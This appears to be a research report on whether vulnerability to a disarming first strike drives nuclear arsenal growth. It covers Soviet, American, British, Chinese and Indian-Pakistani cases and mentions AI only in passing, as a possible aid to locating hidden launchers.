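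### The Soviet build-up after 1962

The missiles America ordered during the false alarm helped make Soviet vulnerability real. When the two countries confronted each other over Cuba in October 1962, the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory. In a much-repeated story, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. If the story is true, it is as much evidence of resentment at being coerced as of fear of being disarmed.

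CNDP's estimates show no sudden jump in the growth of the Soviet warhead stockpile after the Cuban missile crisis. The stockpile grew by 866 in 1961, 851 in 1962, 916 in 1963, 983 in 1964 and 908 in 1965. However, estimates of a secret arsenal may hide year-to-year changes, and a decision made in 1962 would have produced most of its missiles several years later. The growth in long-range missiles fits this timing better. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 modern intercontinental missiles, according to records from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, cited in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008). The United States had about 1,050.

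Almost all the Soviet missiles were in silos that could withstand a blast of only 30 pounds per square inch, about a hundredth of what Press assumed for a modern Russian silo. Podvig writes that a force this fragile effectively restricted the Soviet Union to striking first. That seems a little too strong, because an attacker would still have needed to hit more than a thousand silos. Long and Green say that during the 1960s the Soviet arsenal became much more likely to survive an attack, as launchers multiplied, silos got harder and crews learned to fire within minutes instead of hours.

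In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor, BDM, interviewed former Soviet generals, weapons designers and analysts. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly all said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American silos close together and poorly protected. Soviet officers could not see why anyone would build them that way unless the United States meant to fire first.

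Former officials have a reason to describe their old weapons as defensive, and memories fade, but some of what they told BDM was unflattering. In the 1960s, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other military leaders thought retaliation after a surprise attack would be nearly impossible, so they wanted to be able to attack as soon as they saw the Americans preparing to. Fear of a first strike had thus made Soviet forces more dangerous as well as larger. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing such a pre-emptive attack.

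At the end of the decade, Soviet generals, designers and politicians argued over whether to keep the vulnerable missiles or build a force that could retaliate. The dispute was so fierce that it became known as the "small civil war". Those who wanted a force that could retaliate largely won, and the Soviet Union decided to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos.

Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union added warheads to its missiles mainly to have more available for retaliation. By 1979 it could expect more than 200 of its multiple-warhead missiles to survive an American attack. These missiles carried an average of about six warheads, so some 1,200 warheads would have been left, compared with 200 if each missile had carried one.

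The other purchases also fit a fear of attack. Soviet engineers redesigned guidance systems so that missiles could launch after a nearby nuclear explosion, and spent years making the electronics resistant to radiation. The government built warning radars and a command network that could work during an attack. It also developed a self-steering warhead that would have been valuable for destroying American silos, but did not deploy it in the late 1970s or early 1980s.

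Yet the arms industry greatly influenced the size of the build-up. The Soviet Union deployed three multiple-warhead missiles at once, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. BDM's interviewees said industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industrial managers objected that people would lose their jobs. Marshall, who had commissioned the interviews for the Pentagon, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much power.

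Some American conservatives doubt that the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that opponents of missile defence in the 1960s and 1970s predicted that Soviet missile deployments would stop if the United States held back, but the deployments continued. This is a fair criticism of the theory that each side simply copied the other. But the United States held back only on defences and the number of its launchers. Its missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying more warheads, so Soviet generals still had good reason to worry about their silos.

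Fear of a first strike was probably the main reason for harder silos, and a strong reason for both the missile build-up of the 1960s and the multiple warheads of the 1970s. But it poorly explains the overall scale of arsenal growth. Soviet planners wanted 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s and meant to stay at that level, but the total Soviet stockpile doubled between 1975 and 1985, to more than 38,000.

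### Why the United States adopted multiple warheads

The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the early 1960s. American intelligence also noticed a second system, which it called the Tallinn line, and some analysts thought it could intercept missiles over much of the Soviet Union. If they were right, even a large retaliatory force might not have got through. Putting multiple warheads on each missile was an obvious answer. The United States feared losing warheads in flight, which, like losing them on the ground, reduces the number that reach their targets.

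In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that planners had first wanted multiple warheads because they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, and had only later realised that the same warheads would help against missile defences. Cost was another reason. McNamara was trying to hold the Air Force to 1,000 Minutemen, and putting three warheads on a missile was cheaper than building two more missiles and silos.

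The Tallinn line turned out to be a defence against aircraft. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a small number of interceptors. The United States had begun deploying multiple-warhead missiles two years earlier, and it continued after the treaty. By the mid-1970s its land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads, according to Podvig, although the number of missiles had hardly changed.

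The programme did not slow after the treaty, as would be expected if Soviet defences had been the main reason for it. Those defences were therefore one cause at the start and increasingly a pretext. The longer target list and the low price explain more, especially for the land-based missiles, whose new warheads were also useful for attacking Soviet silos.

The total American stockpile barely reflects the addition of warheads to missiles, one of the most important changes in the arms race, because the United States was retiring thousands of older and shorter-range weapons at the same time. The total fell from a peak of 31,255 in 1967 to 26,008 in 1970, rose to 28,537 in 1974 and then fell again.

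Neither Moscow's defence system nor the American one, which operated only in 1975 and 1976, could cope with multiple warheads, according to a paper from the Virginia Military Institute.

### Chevaline

Britain had the same problem with a much smaller force. The one submarine it could count on having at sea carried 16 American-made Polaris missiles. Each missile had three warheads, which could not be aimed at separate targets and fell so close together that one nuclear-armed interceptor might disable all three.

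By the early 1970s, 64 interceptors defended Moscow. A British submarine would have launched 16 clusters of warheads, so the defenders could have fired four interceptors at each. British planners believed their force had to be able to destroy Moscow without American help, and they were no longer sure it could.

Britain responded to Soviet missile defences with a secret programme called Chevaline. Engineers replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with a device that released decoys, and hardened the other two against the radiation from an interceptor's explosion. If each of a submarine's 16 missiles could release 20 objects that Soviet radars could not tell apart, the 64 interceptors would face 320 objects instead of 16 clusters, even though the submarine carried 32 warheads instead of 48.

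Britain could have bought the newer American Poseidon missile, with its multiple independently aimed warheads, but ministers thought it too expensive and politically awkward. They could also have decided that threatening other Soviet cities was enough, which would have cost nothing. Britain needed Chevaline because of the standard it had set itself as well as the Soviet interceptors.

The timing and design of the Chevaline programme both fit a fear that British missiles would not get through Soviet defences. Prestige is a weak explanation, because governments of both parties hid the programme until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that it would cost about £1 billion. The weapons laboratory at Aldermaston also had an interest in keeping its designers busy, which may help to explain why the work survived repeated delays and rising costs.

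The first submarine with Chevaline went on patrol in 1982. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the British stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s and fell to about 350 by 1985. Most of that fall had other causes, but Chevaline reduced the number of warheads on each missile by a third, so Britain, which had doubted its ability to retaliate, ended up with fewer warheads at sea.

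### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s many Americans shared Nitze's fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. They called the early and mid-1980s, before new missiles would be ready, a "window of vulnerability". In 1978 American intelligence projected that by 1988 only about 17 of 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each silo.

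The projection depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. American analysts estimated that half of the latest ones would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. The Soviet test records that Podvig found show a distance of 350 to 400 metres. Suppose a Soviet warhead could destroy a silo from 300 metres away and every missile worked. By the standard silo formula, two warheads with a median miss of 250 metres would destroy a silo 86 percent of the time, leaving about 140 of 1,000 silos. With a median miss of 375 metres, they would destroy it 59 percent of the time, leaving about 410.

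Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence thought it had a decade earlier. Even if the estimates had been right, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers.

The belief still helped to justify the MX missile, the more accurate Trident II submarine missile and President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile shield. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but recommended putting the MX into existing Minuteman silos. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles in those silos.

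By the time the United States put MX missiles in its silos, vulnerability was mostly a pretext for the missile, whose accuracy made it good at destroying Soviet silos. A government that feared for its silos would hardly have put its most valuable missiles in them. The mistaken fear led to more threatening weapons, but the American stockpile stayed between about 22,900 and 23,600 warheads from 1981 to 1987.

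These weapons made Soviet silos more vulnerable. In 1979 about 40 percent of the silos could still withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch, and the number of missiles likely to survive was falling as American accuracy improved. Moscow responded partly through diplomacy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Soviet negotiators used the idea of strategic stability, which they based on both sides remaining vulnerable, to restrain Reagan's build-up. In 1985 the Soviet Union also began deploying the Topol, a single-warhead missile carried on a truck instead of kept in a silo, and by 1990 it had 288. Its total number of land-based intercontinental missiles stayed at about 1,400 because the Topols replaced older ones.

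### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

Cold War analysts usually assumed that submarines and mobile missiles were safe. Long and Green used declassified documents, memoirs and naval histories to show that the United States was much better at finding them than those analysts realised.

American listening posts on the seabed used a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of miles with little loss. The first Soviet missile submarines had short-range missiles, so they had to pass through the Greenland gap to threaten America. The listening posts gave American attack submarines a rough area to search. An attack submarine could then follow its target quietly, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

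In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class of submarine, whose missiles could reach America from waters near the Soviet Union. Western analysts called these protected waters bastions. The bastions were too shallow to contain the deep layer of water that carries sound over long distances. Soviet leaders knew something about the danger because they had a spy ring inside the US Navy. Owen Coté, a historian of submarine warfare whom Long and Green cite, thinks Soviet behaviour shows that these leaders took the threat seriously.

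The United States followed the Soviet missile submarines. It towed long lines of underwater microphones behind ships near the bastions, developed sensors that it could lay quickly in a crisis, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how American naval strategy openly included hunting missile submarines by the 1980s. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that his forces could identify individual Soviet submarines and seriously damage the missile fleet at very short notice.

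Mobile missiles were harder to target. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Topol mobile missile appeared, Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack targets that could move. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the mobile force. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and the units had to communicate with each other and with headquarters. By listening for months, analysts could learn which places the crews used.

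Attacking mobile launchers would still have been difficult. A 1988 Air Force study found a way to give ten Minuteman missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes. The missiles would then have flown for 25 minutes. In those 37 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have reached any point within an area of about 1,900 square kilometres. The United States planned a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

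The evidence is much better for submarines than for mobile missiles. Censors have blacked out all of the National Security Agency's two-page account of its work on mobile missiles. A Russian officer wrote that American satellites had located rail-mobile missiles by intercepting their radio signals, but his information came from the Western press. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

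The failure to find Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 is probably weak evidence that mobile missiles are safe, though sceptics often cite it as proof. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and the Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier, so there was little to intercept. A nuclear force that relied on couriers would be slow to retaliate and hard to control. The Soviet mobile force was larger, used radios and had been under observation for years.

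US tracking of Soviet submarines could have led Moscow to build more warheads only if Moscow had noticed it, so what Moscow knew matters more here than what the US Navy could do. Soviet submarines were probably in most danger in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before the Delta-class submarines arrived. The clearest Soviet response was to give submarines longer-range missiles and keep the submarines near home. The Soviet Union also put more warheads on its submarine missiles, but it was doing the same with its land-based missiles, which American submarines did not threaten.

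## Is China's build-up a response to vulnerability?

For decades either superpower might have been able to destroy China's nuclear force in a first strike, and Chinese leaders built few extra weapons in response. Around 2020 they began building quickly. In its 2020 report, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the "low 200s". By January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

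The Pentagon's starting figure may exaggerate the growth. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* (2020) points out that the figure described late 2019 and counted only "operational" warheads, which might leave out those for missiles not yet in service. The Federation's estimate for that date was 290. The stockpile has therefore roughly tripled from the Pentagon's starting figure, or slightly more than doubled from the Federation's.

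The growth of China's arsenal has also slowed. The Pentagon's estimates passed 400 warheads in 2022, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024, but China added only about 20 in 2025, according to the SIPRI figures in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 76 a year.

### Half a century with a small force

China's first leaders wanted nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could threaten them with impunity, and thought a few would be enough. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) quotes Prime Minister Zhou Enlai saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, wanted a "rudimentary means of counter strike". *Certainty of Uncertainty*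 (Wu 2013) takes this to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible but not assured.

China relied heavily on hiding its weapons. Crews kept mobile missiles in tunnels in peacetime and would have driven them to concealed sites in a crisis. Wu describes several weaknesses in this plan. An enemy could collapse the tunnel entrances and trap the missiles inside. A launch unit for the medium-range DF-21 included five support vehicles as well as the launcher, which made it easier to spot. Crews could also fire only from launch sites surveyed in advance, so an enemy could prevent a launch by destroying all those sites, even without hitting any missiles.

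Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used an exchange model to estimate how much of this force would have survived a first strike and been able to hit back. Wu modeled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. China was especially exposed in 2000, before it had truck-mounted solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. It had them by 2010, but still could not be confident of landing even one warhead.

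Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low, much closer to first-strike uncertainty than to assured retaliation. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu said this was because Chinese leaders trusted the taboo against using nuclear weapons and cared more about keeping political control of their weapons than about making sure the weapons would survive.

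The inputs to a model like this are very uncertain. *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, which replicates and extends Wu's work, recommends using a range of values for each doubtful input instead of a single best guess. Using a range can change the result even when the input's average stays the same. Suppose country B has 20 missiles, each with a 6 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 71 percent. If B's generals think the survival rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, the chance that at least one survives falls to 61 percent.

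Wu's results are evidence against the view that vulnerability alone makes an arsenal grow. China was vulnerable for about half a century, but its arsenal stayed small. Lack of money was probably part of the reason, but Zhang reports that China stopped enlarging its arsenal and producing fissile material in the 1980s because its leaders thought they could hit enough Soviet cities. They had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but it was then nearly an ally. A vulnerable state may build more warheads only if it adopts a more demanding standard for how much retaliation is enough, faces a more threatening enemy, or both.

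### What China has built

In 2013, Wu listed four ways to make retaliation certain: owning a very large number of weapons, always keeping a quiet missile submarine at sea, launching missiles from silos on warning, and keeping mobile missiles constantly moving at random. China could not do any of these at the time, but it has since made progress on at least the first three.

The table uses estimates from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

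| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles on land | 475 | more than 400 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles on trucks | 300 | about 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72, if each missile carries one |
| H-6N bombers | about 20 | up to 20 |

China has 475 launchers, far more than before, and a little over 300 of them may have missiles. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, cited Pentagon estimates of about 60 Chinese intercontinental missiles in 2011 and 100 in 2020.

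Most of the new launchers are silos. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 of them for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. China is also adding 30 silos to the 18 it already had for its older liquid-fuel missile, the DF-5.

Attacking these silos would use up a large share of an attacker's warheads. Aiming two warheads at each of the 18 old silos would have taken 36 warheads. Doing the same to all 368 would take 736, or about 42 percent of those the United States has deployed. If every silo held a missile and was as hard as Press assumes Russian silos are, an attack as successful as Press's modern estimate would leave about 15 missiles, compared with fewer than one when there were 18 silos. The United States could fire about three of its 44 interceptors at each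 surviving missile. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success, one or two warheads would still get through on average, even without decoys.

It is unclear how many of the silos are loaded. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the 320. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and saw no widespread loading, but they can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Some silos may not have worked at first. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some with defective lids. Covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen that spring, probably to allow repairs.

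The silo fields also break with China's old reliance on secrecy. In 2013 Wu wrote that, in the Chinese view, revealing silo locations would weaken deterrence. But private researchers easily found the new fields in commercial satellite photographs in 2021. China may have decided that it could no longer count on hiding its missiles and needed to give an attacker more targets instead.

China has also continued to add mobile missiles. Seven brigades operate the DF-31AG, whose launcher drives off road more easily than the previous version. About 28 launchers carry the larger DF-41, which may hold up to three warheads.

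The submarines are less useful. By one estimate, the first boats of the current class, the Type 094, were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. Their newest missile, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters, but no part of the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based.

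### Preparing to launch quickly

The Pentagon thinks China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025 and is moving towards launch on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Units normally evacuated, but the commander ordered the crews to fire their missiles on the spot. Chinese reports did not make clear whether the battalion had nuclear weapons.

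Kristensen and colleagues don't think this proves that China has changed its policy. China could be preparing to scatter and fire its missiles quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. It still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It also stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and keeps many of those warheads in a hardened depot in the Qinling mountains. Recent purges of senior officers may have made President Xi Jinping even less willing to hand over warheads in peacetime.

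Chinese leaders appear to worry more about an attack during a crisis or a conventional war than about one without warning. If they mainly feared an attack without warning, they would want warheads on their missiles all the time, but in a crisis or war they would have time to fit them. This fear is more realistic, and it makes American conventional weapons especially important. The three new silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, which Snyder calculated could destroy a silo with a near-direct hit.

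### What Chinese strategists were afraid of

Chinese strategists worried about American technology long before construction began. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), an American advocacy group, summarised a paper by two Chinese authors, Li and Nie. They argued that US interceptors could make Chinese leaders doubt their ability to retaliate after a massive American first strike. They also warned that mobile missiles would become much more vulnerable if the United States learned to track them with radar satellites.

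*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examined more recent Chinese debates and found that strategists increasingly believed American non-nuclear capabilities threatened China's nuclear forces. They were also more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a war, partly because the conventional balance in the region had shifted and partly because Washington had developed lower-yield warheads.

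In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Fravel and colleagues call the dilemma between the United States and China "entangled" because both conventional and nuclear weapons contribute to it. For example, a conventional missile that the United States buys to defend Taiwan might also be able to destroy a Chinese nuclear launcher. Fravel and colleagues found little evidence that China had abandoned its strategy of retaliation, but plenty that it was changing its forces to make retaliation more reliable. China has also turned to cyberweapons, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could disable American missile defences.

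Some of the Chinese writing is unusually good evidence because it appeared before outsiders discovered the silo fields, so it could not have been an excuse for a build-up they already knew about. In 2018 two Chinese scholars wrote that their country's nuclear forces lacked redundancy, and that this might encourage Washington to threaten China. In 2019 several writers, mostly connected with the Rocket Force's engineering university, argued for a mix of missiles on trucks, on trains and in silos, and said that work on the silos had to speed up.

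Other strategists thought mobile missiles were the better choice, and public articles may not reflect what Xi was hearing in private. But the articles show that at least some people close to the missile force considered it too vulnerable and discussed silos as one remedy.

AI cannot have had much to do with the original decision. Zhang believes that Xi's government set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, well before the recent advances in AI. Zhang names American counterforce weapons and missile defences as the main threats. Li and Nie's concern about radar satellites is closer to the fear that AI could help an attacker find hidden launchers, since the attacker would need software to analyse the images quickly.

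Chinese planners seem concerned that their nuclear forces could be found. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kaufman and Waidelich that describes Chinese efforts to make these forces harder to detect. Better American AI could therefore affect later choices, such as how many silos to fill or whether to stop at 1,000 warheads. But China's build-up so far is evidence about the effects of missile defences, accurate weapons and sensors in general, and only indirectly about the effects of AI.

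### The case for politics

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks American weapons were not the main reason for the build-up. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he accepts that they influenced Chinese planning but points out that American weapons improved gradually and fairly predictably, whereas China's arsenal grew suddenly. China did not expand its arsenal much after Reagan announced plans for a missile shield in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

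The 1983 comparison is weak because China was then preparing to fight the Soviet Union. The 2002 comparison is stronger, but gradual changes in an attacker's abilities can create a sudden demand for warheads, because the number a state needs climbs steeply once few would survive an attack. China also had much more money to spend in 2020 than in 2002.

Zhao adds that silos are not the best answer to missile defences. China could have built better decoys, or missiles that manoeuvre or approach from unexpected directions, as Russia has done. This is a good argument against missile defence as the only cause of the build-up, but Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike. The alternatives have drawbacks too. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that goes into orbit and comes down before completing a full circle of the Earth. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment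 Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026), such a weapon could evade American defences by approaching at very low altitude, but the missile would have to carry a much smaller payload.

Many Chinese nuclear experts were apparently surprised by the build-up. Senior experts were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible shortly before the silo fields became public. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (Liu 2020), published eight months after construction of the silos began, a former colonel says that two decades of work had ensured China could retaliate after a first strike. Zhao reports that many experts say privately that they still don't understand the military reason for the expansion.

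Retired officers are unlikely to tell a newspaper that their country's deterrent doesn't work, and the engineers who wanted more silos did see a military reason for them. But Zhao's evidence suggests that the decision didn't result from a broad debate among specialists. Xi has concentrated power and sidelined many of the traditional nuclear experts, while letting the armed forces modernise faster than under his predecessors.

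Zhao's last argument is based on Beijing's reaction when researchers found the silos. State media dismissed them as windmills, and officials later denied that China was greatly expanding its arsenal. If American weapons were the reason for the silos, China could have said so and put pressure on Washington. Secrecy is normal for the Chinese nuclear programme, and a government might not want to advertise that its missiles are vulnerable. But Chinese officials had already complained in public that new American missiles in Asia could threaten their nuclear forces, so it is hard to explain why they didn't give a similar reason for the silos.

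Zhao thinks Xi expected relations with the United States to worsen and decided that a larger arsenal would make Washington treat China with more respect. As relations deteriorated, Xi sped up the build-up. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises a later essay in which Zhao says Chinese leaders believed that looking weak encouraged American assertiveness.

Zhang and Zhao both think the build-up began when Chinese leaders came to see the United States as a greater danger. But Zhang thinks the leaders mainly wanted to be able to retaliate, while Zhao thinks they also wanted to change American behaviour in peacetime. Limits on American missile defences and counterforce weapons should slow the build-up if Zhang is right, but if Zhao is right they might achieve little unless relations between the two countries also improved. Nobody has tried such limits, so there isn't yet enough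 evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Status, Taiwan and superiority

Chinese leaders have long connected nuclear weapons with status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not be a major power without them, and Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of great-power status in 2016. But Deng and his successors said much the same thing while keeping the arsenal small, so status alone cannot explain why it grew when it did. A desire for status also fits poorly with China's secrecy about its silos, though it fits better with the September 2025 military parade, where China publicly displayed a bomber-launched nuclear missile for the first time.

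A larger arsenal could also help China in a war over Taiwan by discouraging the United States from intervening or using nuclear weapons. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two exercises that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran in 2022. In these exercises, China's larger and more diverse arsenal was more likely to survive, but it also let the players on the Chinese side threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes.

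*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports on a Heritage Foundation exercise set three weeks into a war in 2030. The designers gave China an advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons at the start, and this limited what the American side could do. War games can show how players might use an arsenal, but they are weak evidence of why the real government built it.

The DF-26 is the best evidence for the Taiwan explanation. It can reach the American base on Guam but not the continental United States, and the Pentagon says it is accurate enough to suit a low-yield warhead. But *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists it with a 425-kiloton warhead, which is poorly suited to a limited strike. The missile can also hit India and much of Russia, and most of the launchers probably have conventional missions. The case that the build-up is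 meant for coercion would be much stronger if China deployed large numbers of low-yield warheads.

American officials have gone further, suggesting that China wants to match or surpass the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) predicts that China could become a nuclear peer in quality, with precise missiles and a choice of warhead yields. But the Commission counts a secure second-strike capability as part of being a peer, so its prediction is partly consistent with the view that China wants to be able to retaliate.

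China's build-up appears too small to be part of a plan to disarm the United States. Aiming two warheads at each of America's 450 silos would take 900, more than China's entire stockpile. With 1,000 warheads, China would have only 100 left for all other targets, and it would still have no good way to destroy American submarines at sea. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

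The next table compares China's main purchases with the different explanations.

| What China has bought | Would it help against a disarming strike? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 320 silos far inland | Yes, by adding aim points out of range of conventional cruise missiles | A wish to look stronger to Washington |
| More mobile missiles | Yes, if the crews can hide them | Status |
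| Early-warning satellites | Yes, if they allow missiles to leave in time | A future missile defence system |
| Orbital weapon, tested but perhaps not deployed | Only by getting past missile defences | A surprise attack on American command posts |
| Nuclear DF-26 missiles | A little, against bases in Asia | Limited strikes, or deterring India and Russia |
| Noisy submarines | A little, in protected waters | Status, the navy's interests, or practice for better submarines |
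| Bombers without intercontinental range | Very little against the United States | Status, or regional strikes |

Fear of a disarming strike explains the largest purchases best, particularly the silos. It does not explain the bombers well, and it explains the timing only if something else made Chinese leaders less willing to tolerate a long-standing weakness. The most likely causes of that change are their growing hostility to the United States, Xi's personal authority and China's greater wealth. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that there was a single reason for the build-up. Besides survival and missile defence, they list prestige, greater readiness, a better balance between missiles in silos and missiles on trucks, and improvements in American, Russian and Indian forces.

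### Why forecasters got China wrong

In 2015 the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel expected China to keep the smallest arsenal that could assure retaliation, and to enlarge its intercontinental missile force only modestly. They had good reason to, since China had behaved this way for 50 years and earlier predictions of rapid growth had been wrong. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency predicted over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon eventually reported.

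Cunningham and Fravel may have been right about China's aim but wrong about how many weapons it would require. Chinese officials still say they keep nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but they have never said what that level is. A government that wants 100 warheads to survive a first strike could describe 200 as the minimum if it expects half to survive, and 1,000 if it expects a tenth to survive. By Zhang's account, Chinese leaders were reconsidering the size of the force while Cunningham and Fravel were writing.

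Forecasters who expected growth also misjudged its speed. The Arms Control Association (2020) reported that the Pentagon predicted China would "at least double" its stockpile. By the Pentagon's figures, the stockpile doubled in only about three years. In 2022 the Pentagon predicted 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues think it came from extending the recent growth rate, a method that works badly when a government can speed up or stop its build-up.

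A forecast based on vulnerability alone would also have failed, because it would have predicted a large Chinese build-up in the 1980s or around 2000, when the force was most exposed. Even if analysts could measure how much AI had increased a country's vulnerability, they would still have to guess how much vulnerability its leaders would accept, and leaders can change their minds within a year or two.

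The physical limits on China's build-up are easier to observe. In 2023 China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, perhaps enough for 1,000 warheads. Zhang thinks fissile material is less of a constraint than many analysts assume, but a force much larger than 1,000 would probably need new production. China is building two reactors at Xiapu that could, by some estimates, make more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly 110 warheads at about three kilograms each. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, but it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

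## Have other nuclear-armed states reacted in the same way?

Pakistan's case suggests that vulnerability alone does not make arsenals grow. India, its main rival, has a far larger economy and stronger conventional forces, and several senior Indian officials have written about destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could use them. Pakistan also has reactors and enrichment plants to make material for more warheads, but the best public estimate of its stockpile has not changed since 2023.

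### India's interest in a disarming strike

India blames Pakistan for supporting militants such as those who killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. The Indian army planned quick, limited invasions as punishment, and Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range missile that could use a small nuclear weapon against the invading troops. India officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first and threatens massive retaliation if anyone uses them against it. *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), by the political scientists Clary and Narang, argues that if India carried out this threat by destroying Pakistani cities, Pakistan's long-range missiles could destroy Indian ones. Some Indian officials therefore want to be able to destroy those missiles first.

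Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that if Pakistan used a battlefield nuclear weapon, India would be free to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that India would need to find, track and destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night, in all weather. Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked in 2016 why India should bind itself not to strike first, though he said this was a personal opinion. The government neither endorsed nor disowned these views.

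India has also been buying equipment that would help. In 2003 the sharpest images from its own satellites had a resolution of about six metres, which was enough to spot an aircraft hangar but rarely a truck. By 2018 it had at least six satellites with a resolution of one metre or better, two radar satellites that could take images through cloud, and Israeli drones that could fly over almost any part of Pakistan. Clary and Narang describe how one drone could circle above a storage site and follow every launcher that left it. They don't discuss AI, but software could make it much easier to follow many vehicles at once.

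Clary and Narang still doubt that India could disarm Pakistan. Destroying 90 percent of Pakistan's long-range missiles would leave about five, and India cannot yet rely on its interceptors to stop them. Pakistan's aircraft would be even harder to eliminate once dispersed. Aiming two warheads at each of the 11 main air bases and one at each of 67 other airfields the aircraft might use would take 89 warheads, and India had only 130 to 140. Pakistani pilots also practise flying from motorways. Even aircraft that stay at their base can spread out. RAND's 1954 study of American bomber bases found that moving aircraft to the edge of an airfield cut the share lost to a 40-kiloton bomb from 80 to 22 percent.

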